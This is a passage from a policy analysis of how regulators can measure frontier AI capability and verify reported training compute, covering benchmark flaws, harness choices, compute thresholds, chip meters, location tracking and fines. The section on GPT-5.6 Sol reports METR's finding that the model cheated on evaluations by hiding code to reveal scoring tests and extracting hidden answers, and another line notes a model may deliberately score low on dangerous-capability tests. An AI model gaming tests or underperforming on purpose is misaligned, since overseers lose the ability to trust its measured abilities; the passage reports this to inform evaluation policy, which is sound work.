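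The 59.4 per cent applies only to these difficult problems, but the 82 faulty ones still make up 16.4 per cent of the whole benchmark. An excellent programmer who had never seen the answers might therefore score only about 84 per cent. The best model scored 80.9 per cent. A sample of 50 problems would typically include about eight faulty ones. On such a sample, random variation alone would give a margin of error of about 11 points for a model with a true score of 80 per cent.

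Models had also seen some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, and each of the three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible, which are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. The audit doesn't show how much of any model's score came from memory. It also doesn't show that any developer trained on the answers deliberately, since the problems came from public code that developers use for training anyway.

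OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on it rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher had identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers had identified 249.

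Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them. The engineers thought the main problem in 9.4 per cent of tasks was that the tests would accept an incomplete repair. If all the other broken tasks had been impossible, no model could have scored above about 75 per cent, so models that scored 80 per cent must have met some requirements they had not been given, either by guessing well or by knowing the original code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

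### The software around the model

A model takes a test through other software, called a harness, which passes it the questions, carries out its actions and determines what it can remember. In September 2026 the choice of harness made a large difference to scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people.

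ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and condense long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
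|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. OpenAI had seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when it could keep its reasoning and condense old messages. Before that, the model had to work out the game again at every move.

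The right harness depends on the purpose of the measurement. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare developers under the same conditions, which suits a law that defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. OpenAI's settings are closer to what its customers use. Someone assessing how dangerous a model is should use the most effective harness available, because an attacker would too.

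The higher number is also better publicity. The opening of OpenAI's launch announcement gave Astra's score as 99.9 per cent without naming the harness. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared this with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on that harness, so the like-for-like increase was about eightfold, but the mixed comparison made it look almost thirteenfold. ARC Prize had published both of Astra's scores, so OpenAI selectively emphasised the higher one but did not conceal the lower one.

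A clearer case of selective publication involved Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. In 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions there before releasing Llama 4, and that developers could withhold results they didn't like. Even if all the versions tested are equally good, the best score will overstate their ability. With ten versions and random variation of 2 points (one standard deviation), it will be about 3 points too high on average.

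### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

METR (2026) tried in June to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness. The model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the instructions prohibited. In some tasks, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

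The result depended on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense because the model hasn't done the work. But the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, in which case the 11.3-hour estimate is too low. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming the model would have failed, but it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. That is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success credits the model with programming it didn't do.

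The choice also changes the ranking. Transformer notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours, was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would have been far ahead of both. If a law had set a threshold of 40 hours, the model would have been below it under METR's normal rule and above it under either alternative.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI had shared, to judge that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It also concluded that the model wouldn't make fully automated AI research possible. A fixed legal threshold leaves no room for this kind of expert judgment.

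A regulator could require testers to publish the result under each scoring rule and report the cheating separately. Finding hidden tests is a poor measure of ordinary programming, but it takes some hacking skill, and scoring it only as failure could hide that from the regulator. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat, so two testers could get different horizons for the same model even with the same tasks and scoring rule.

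### How capability compares with compute

The two kinds of measure can classify the same models in opposite ways. The table compares training compute, calculated with the 6 × P × D formula from figures the developers published, with the index from Hobbhahn and colleagues:

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Capability index | Above GPT-4o (0.99)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.52 | No |
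| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 × 10^24 | No | 1.11 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.83 | Yes |

The index values come from a rough demonstration, but the difference between Llama and DeepSeek-V3 is large. Selecting models by compute captures only the weakest of the three.

Developers can estimate a model's training compute before they can test its capabilities, so Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training. Developers can test partly trained versions during the run, but later training may add abilities that those versions lack.

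Some capability tests cost far less than training a model, which weakens the cost argument for measuring compute instead. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest excluding benchmarks that cost more than about $1,000 to run, so six benchmarks within that limit would cost at most about $6,000. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million at the chip prices Heim and Koessler used. More demanding tests are expensive, however. ARC Prize's twelve runs of Astra, at six effort levels on both harnesses, cost about $360,000 in total, and tests that need human experts can take weeks.

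Compute is also more objective than measured capability. The two standard methods of calculating compute give results that differ by a factor of 1.4 on average, and an auditor can trace the difference to particular inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied by a factor of more than 20 depending on one debatable scoring decision.

Both compute counts and capability tests can be gamed. A developer can use exclusions in the counting rules to report less compute, although actually using less usually weakens the model. A developer can also raise a test score by training on the questions or publishing only the best result. On a test of dangerous ability, the developer or the model itself may have reason to score low. Hobbhahn and colleagues would prohibit training on the test questions and specify exactly how to run each test. If the regulator got a substantially better result with the same method,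 its result would replace the developer's.

### Compute to select models, tests to judge them

Heim and Koessler, who defend using compute as a first filter, would let test results determine which safeguards a developer had to adopt. A regulator could require precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, as long as the developer could remove them if they proved unnecessary.

The main objection is that a model below the compute threshold doesn't get tested, however capable it is. Hooker had raised this about small models in general, and DeepSeek-V3 is an example. Hobbhahn and colleagues think benchmark results may be a more robust guide than compute, partly because the results reflect the quality of the training data. Their first test, MMLU-Pro, is one most developers run anyway. A regulator could keep the compute threshold for early notice and also require a few cheap tests, at release,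 of every general-purpose model above 10^23 FLOP. This would find models like DeepSeek-V3, though only after their developers had trained them.

Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that general capability is also an incomplete filter, because a model behind the frontier in mathematics and programming might still help somebody carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. He would add tests of specific dangers and apply them to any model meant for a high-risk use, such as medical diagnosis, whatever its general score. But he acknowledges that most safety benchmarks are immature and cover only some of the harms that concern regulators. Benchmarks with fixed questions also miss problems that human experts find by trying to make a model misbehave.

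A high score on a well-designed test is good evidence that a model can do something, provided it hadn't seen the answers and didn't cheat. A low score is weaker evidence that it can't, as DeepSeek-R1's 31st place shows. So when a model trained with a lot of compute scores poorly, the regulator should repeat the tests with a different harness before exempting its developer from any duties.

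## Checking what is reported

A regulator can repeat a suspicious capability test, but not a training run that kept thousands of chips busy for three months. To check a compute total, it has to compare the developer's documents with one another, ask someone else who saw the run, or get the information from the chips. European law already lets the Commission demand the documents. Most of the other checks are still proposals.

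### Who reports what, and to whom

The EU's two-week notification is the main duty to report training compute. The European Commission's *Article 52* page adds that a provider must send the information needed to show that its model meets the threshold. The Commission must then publish a list of models with systemic risk, though it may protect trade secrets.

Erben and colleagues suggest that the evidence include the number and type of chips for each phase of training, the expected utilisation, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the assumptions behind the estimate. They point to two chapters of Meta's paper on Llama 3 as an example, although Meta left out full details of its data and schedule. A developer that updates a model continuously never starts a distinct run, so it would notify the Commission when it commits to training that it expects will pass the threshold within a set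 period.

The AI Act also requires technical documentation covering training compute, training time and energy use, which the Commission can request. The Commission first used its power to request information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on 26 August.

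One set of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluation. The other concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. Mondaq does not list training compute among the subjects of the requests, so they are not evidence that the Commission has begun to check compute totals.

Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024) describes a rule that the US Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that year. American companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations and on clusters faster than 10^20 operations per second. The bureau would then have sent them questions about current work, plans for the next six months, ownership of the model's parameters and safety test results, and they would have had 30 days to answer. The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President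 Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

California doesn't collect the training total. A developer decides for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and SB 53 asks for its safety documents but not for the figures behind that decision. The legislature dropped independent audits from the bill and only requires large developers to disclose how far they involved outside evaluators. Illinois provides for a yearly independent audit from 2028, but only for developers that count as large, so one that understated its compute or revenue to stay out of that group would also avoid the audit.

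### Comparing the developer's own figures

A developer can declare a model but understate its compute, or hide the training run altogether. Erben and colleagues discuss checks for both. The table separates what existed in early December 2026 from proposals.

| Check | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Two compute totals for one model | The Commission can request the inputs | A duty to calculate and report both |
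| Cloud companies' records | Billing and performance data | Routine access for regulators |
| Identifying large customers | Checks under US export rules | A general scheme for large training runs |
| Register of clusters | Private estimates, EU energy reports | A duty to declare AI chips |
| Whistleblowers | EU directive and reporting tool | Extra protection for AI staff |
| Chip location | Nvidia software, for some customers | A legal requirement for exported chips |
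| Meters inside chips | Counters designed for debugging | Counters that resist tampering |

A developer that must report both a hardware total and an architecture total has to falsify two calculations instead of one to understate its compute. Suppose it trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but leaves a third of its chip-hours out of the hardware calculation and declares 8 × 10^24. The architecture total is still 1.2 × 10^25, which is 1.5 times the declared hardware total.

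That gap proves nothing, because honest totals can differ by a factor of two. Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach. A developer that cheated carefully would also report 13.3 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, and the two totals would then agree exactly. Comparing the totals exposes crude mistakes and careless lies, but not consistent fraud, because the developer supplies every input.

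Electricity provides a third estimate. If the meter shows that a training run used 10.8 million kilowatt-hours, and each H100 needs 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, the chips ran for a combined 7.2 million hours. Depending on utilisation, the total could be from 5.1 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An electricity reading can therefore reveal chips left out of a report, but not a false utilisation figure. The reading is more convincing if it comes from the utility than from the developer, just as night-time light is a better check on GDP because a finance ministry doesn't produce it.

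The Commission already has the power to request these inputs. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, also lets it demand a model's parameters, its source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, which can be as extensive as the access the provider's own employees have. An inspector can then count the parameters to establish P in the 6 × P × D formula. But the finished model doesn't record how many tokens it was trained on, so a developer could still understate D.

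### Models that are too good for their declared compute

Scaling laws predict performance from compute, so a regulator can also use them to estimate compute from performance. If a model performs much better than others with the same declared total, the developer may have left some compute out. Erben and colleagues suggest using this method for spot checks on models that are supposedly well below the threshold. It could also reveal a model that its developer never declared. Anybody can run public tests on a released model. For closer testing, the Commission can use its power to evaluate models, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on providers' statements.

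Hidden compute looks the same as a better training method. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a developer that leaves 30 per cent of its compute out of its report will appear to be about four months ahead of its competitors, which nobody would find suspicious. But one that leaves out 90 per cent will appear to be more than two years ahead.

Even a large gap between a model's performance and its reported compute can have an innocent explanation. DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute, according to the developers' figures. Efficient methods explain this at least as well as a false report does, and distillation would also produce a high score from little compute. An unexpectedly good result is a reason to ask for records, but it is weak evidence for imposing a fine.

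### Records and people outside the developer's control

A company that rents out chips has billing records of how many a customer had, for how long and how they were connected. These records would expose a developer that left chip-hours out of its reported total. They give only an upper limit on training compute, since the customer may have used some of the hours for inference or failed experiments. Software can help distinguish these uses. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a classifier that recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, using signs such as power use and network traffic. No systematic test has shown how it performs when customers disguise their work.

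Cloud records don't help with developers that own their chips, and they are less independent when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google. A customer can also split its work among several providers. The legal obstacle is larger than the technical one. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need agreements with other countries or a law that applies beyond its borders. Erben and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead voluntarily ask its cloud company for the records and submit them as proof. This would suit an honest developer just below the threshold.

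Cloud companies could help find undeclared training runs by checking the identity of anyone who rents a large amount of compute, much as banks check who owns a company before opening an account for it. Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 that providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue a warning at set fractions of a regulatory threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so a warning at half that threshold would come at 3.5 million. A customer that rented 2.5 million hours from each of three companies would exceed the threshold without triggering a warning at any of them.

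To prevent this, the companies would have to share information about their customers, which would require a law allowing it. The revoked US executive order required American cloud companies to identify foreign customers training powerful models. The November 2026 export rule also makes suppliers check customers, but only to keep computing power from restricted countries. It doesn't verify the total computing power anyone uses for training.

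A regulator could use a register of large clusters to see which companies could have trained a model above the threshold. Erben and colleagues propose compiling one from public announcements, compulsory declarations by owners and reports of large sales by chip makers. Only the compulsory parts need a new law. A developer might omit a cluster, but the regulator could look for it in satellite images or electricity data.

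*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s complete 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, in about a month. A smaller site could therefore still train a model above the threshold if it ran for a few months. Sales records have gaps too. The same paper cites Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips could be traced to their owners. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in the estimate for China, and the others belonged to smaller companies or had no identifiable owner.

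Employees can reveal fraud that comparing documents misses. An engineer who knows that her company used 20 trillion tokens can tell that a reported 13.3 trillion is false, even if the two totals agree. She may also know about a run that the company never declared. The AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a reporting tool that keeps submissions confidential.

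Whistleblowers are unlikely to correct an honest error that nobody in the company has noticed. Few employees may know the total, which makes it easier for the company to guess who reported it. The directive also works through EU countries' national laws, so an engineer in San Francisco or Beijing can report to the Commission but may have to rely on local law if her employer fires her.

### Meters inside the chips

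A counter in each chip could measure utilisation, so it would not have to be estimated. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory use and power. But engineers designed them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through the chip's firmware, the software that controls the hardware. They would therefore be useful for checking a cooperative developer, but not a dishonest one.

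*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes two designs that would be harder to defeat. Petrie proposed adding thousands of small security circuits to the chip. Each would reduce an allowance as the chip worked and block essential functions when the allowance ran out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. The other design puts a separate guard processor next to the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case, where it monitors all instructions and data going in and out. This gives engineers one boundary to protect, but it also creates a single point of failure. Nobody has published how much it would slow the chip.

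Neither design exists as a working product. The paper rates on-chip metering as needing research, and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would then take four more years for enough chips to have it. Even on the optimistic schedule, meters would not be widespread until about 2032. The paper argues that meters only need to make tampering evident, as seals on nuclear material do, because an inspector who finds a broken seal has a reason to investigate.

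A meter also wouldn't show which of a chip's operations count as training. Under one proposal, the developer would save copies of the model during training, so that an inspector could rerun a short stretch from one copy and check whether it produces the next. This could catch false claims about a declared run, but it can't find a run that the developer concealed.

### Where exported chips are

Checking a chip's location is technically easier than counting its operations. A server in a known place sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away, since the signal has to travel there and back. A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, could not reply to a server in Singapore in less than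 about 17 milliseconds. A slow reply is weaker evidence of the chip's location, because the network may be busy.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require location checks for advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. That version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or periodic inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in advance. The text neither forbids nor requires surprise inspections, so the Commerce Department would have to add them.

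The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that the last lawmaker whose approval it needed had agreed to put it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) adds that chip makers would have to tell the government if they suspected a prohibited user had obtained their chips.

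Chip makers have given conflicting accounts of whether tracking chips' locations is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. But at the end of November Nvidia announced that specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. After that announcement it is hard to argue that location tracking is infeasible, but smugglers may still be able to defeat it.

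Location checks address smuggling and improve estimates of how much compute each country holds. They don't verify how much compute a training run used, and they don't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia, the check will correctly place that chip in Malaysia.

### When a penalty deters false reporting

A company that cares only about money will report truthfully if the expected penalty for a false report exceeds the gain:

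p × F > G

Here *p* is the probability that the regulator detects and proves the false report, F is the penalty and G is what the company gains by misreporting. Suppose the company saves 5 million dollars or euros by avoiding safety duties, so G is 5 million. The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

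| Law and developer | Maximum fine | Detection must be likelier than |
|---|---|---|
| California, one violation | $1 million | No probability is high enough |
| EU, turnover of €20 billion | €600 million | 0.8 per cent |
| EU, turnover of €1 billion | €30 million | 17 per cent |
| EU, no turnover | €15 million | 33 per cent |

California's fine can't deter this company even if detection is certain, because paying $1 million to save $5 million is profitable. The $1 million maximum applies to each violation, so a court might count each missing document separately. Six violations could bring the fine to $6 million, but that would deter the company only if the chance of detection were above 83 per cent.

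The European fine is large enough to deter a rich developer even if the Commission rarely detects violations. It is much less of a threat to a new laboratory that has investors' money but no sales, and revenue thresholds miss such developers too. Fines under US export controls depend instead on the size of the deal. According to Mondaq, the civil maximum is about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A smuggler who makes a 30 per cent profit on each sale would be deterred if the chance of detection were above 15 per cent and the government could collect the money.

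A company may lose more from exposure than from the fine. If a developer caught misreporting in California also lost $99 million in profit because customers no longer trusted it, its total loss would be $100 million, and a detection probability above 5 per cent would be enough to deter it. The risk of losing trust deters a company that sells to banks and hospitals more than one that gives its models away.

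Losing access to the European market could cost even more. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. If there is a risk of serious damage, it can also order urgent interim measures before opening proceedings for a fine. But thousands of businesses might depend on a model, and developers know the Commission would hesitate to withdraw it over a disputed compute total.

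The formula omits much of what determines a real decision. The Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted, so the fine may be far below the maximum. If it were a tenth of the maximum, only a detection probability above 8 per cent would deter the developer with €20 billion in turnover. A breach is also hard to prove, especially when a false total lies within the permitted 30 per cent margin.

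The Commission normally has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine, and an investigation can extend the period to ten. If a false report has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered each year, the chance over five years is about 10 per cent, but a company that avoids its duties for all that time also saves more. Nobody can yet estimate *p* from experience, because the Commission's power to fine these providers is too new. The manager who signs the report may also care more about this year's bonus than about a fine that shareholders might pay years later.

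### Confidentiality, cost and surveillance

Developers object that the figures needed for a check are trade secrets. A competitor that learned a model's parameters, training tokens and utilisation would know a good deal about how to build it. The EU's rules include fairly detailed protections against this. The Commission has to consider an outside expert's security, and their ownership links and contracts with AI companies over at least the previous year. When it proposes a fine, only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may normally see the unredacted file.

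Access to the model itself is a harder case. The Commission can make a provider stop logging what the Commission's inspectors do, so that the provider can't learn the tests and prepare for them. But without those logs, it would be harder to find the source of a leak. For a compute check, the Commission could reduce the risk of a leak by counting the parameters on the provider's own machines instead of taking a copy of the model.

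Developers already calculate compute and utilisation to plan their training, and cloud companies keep billing records, so sending a regulator a summary should be cheap. Redesigning chips or stationing inspectors in data centres would cost far more and would affect owners who have done nothing wrong. A regulator could ask every developer for two totals and reserve the expensive checks for models near the threshold or developers whose figures don't agree.

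Critics can also fairly describe customer checks and chip tracking as surveillance. A record of chip-hours contains no messages or code, which partly answers the objection, but it can still reveal that a company is preparing a large new model. Location tracking could also worry foreign governments, because a chip that sends its location to its American manufacturer might one day receive a command to shut down. Erben and colleagues would reserve the most intrusive methods, such as intelligence gathering on undeclared clusters, for high-risk companies suspected of persistent fraud. That limit protects ordinary customers, but it could also let a company that has never come under suspicion hide a cluster for longer.
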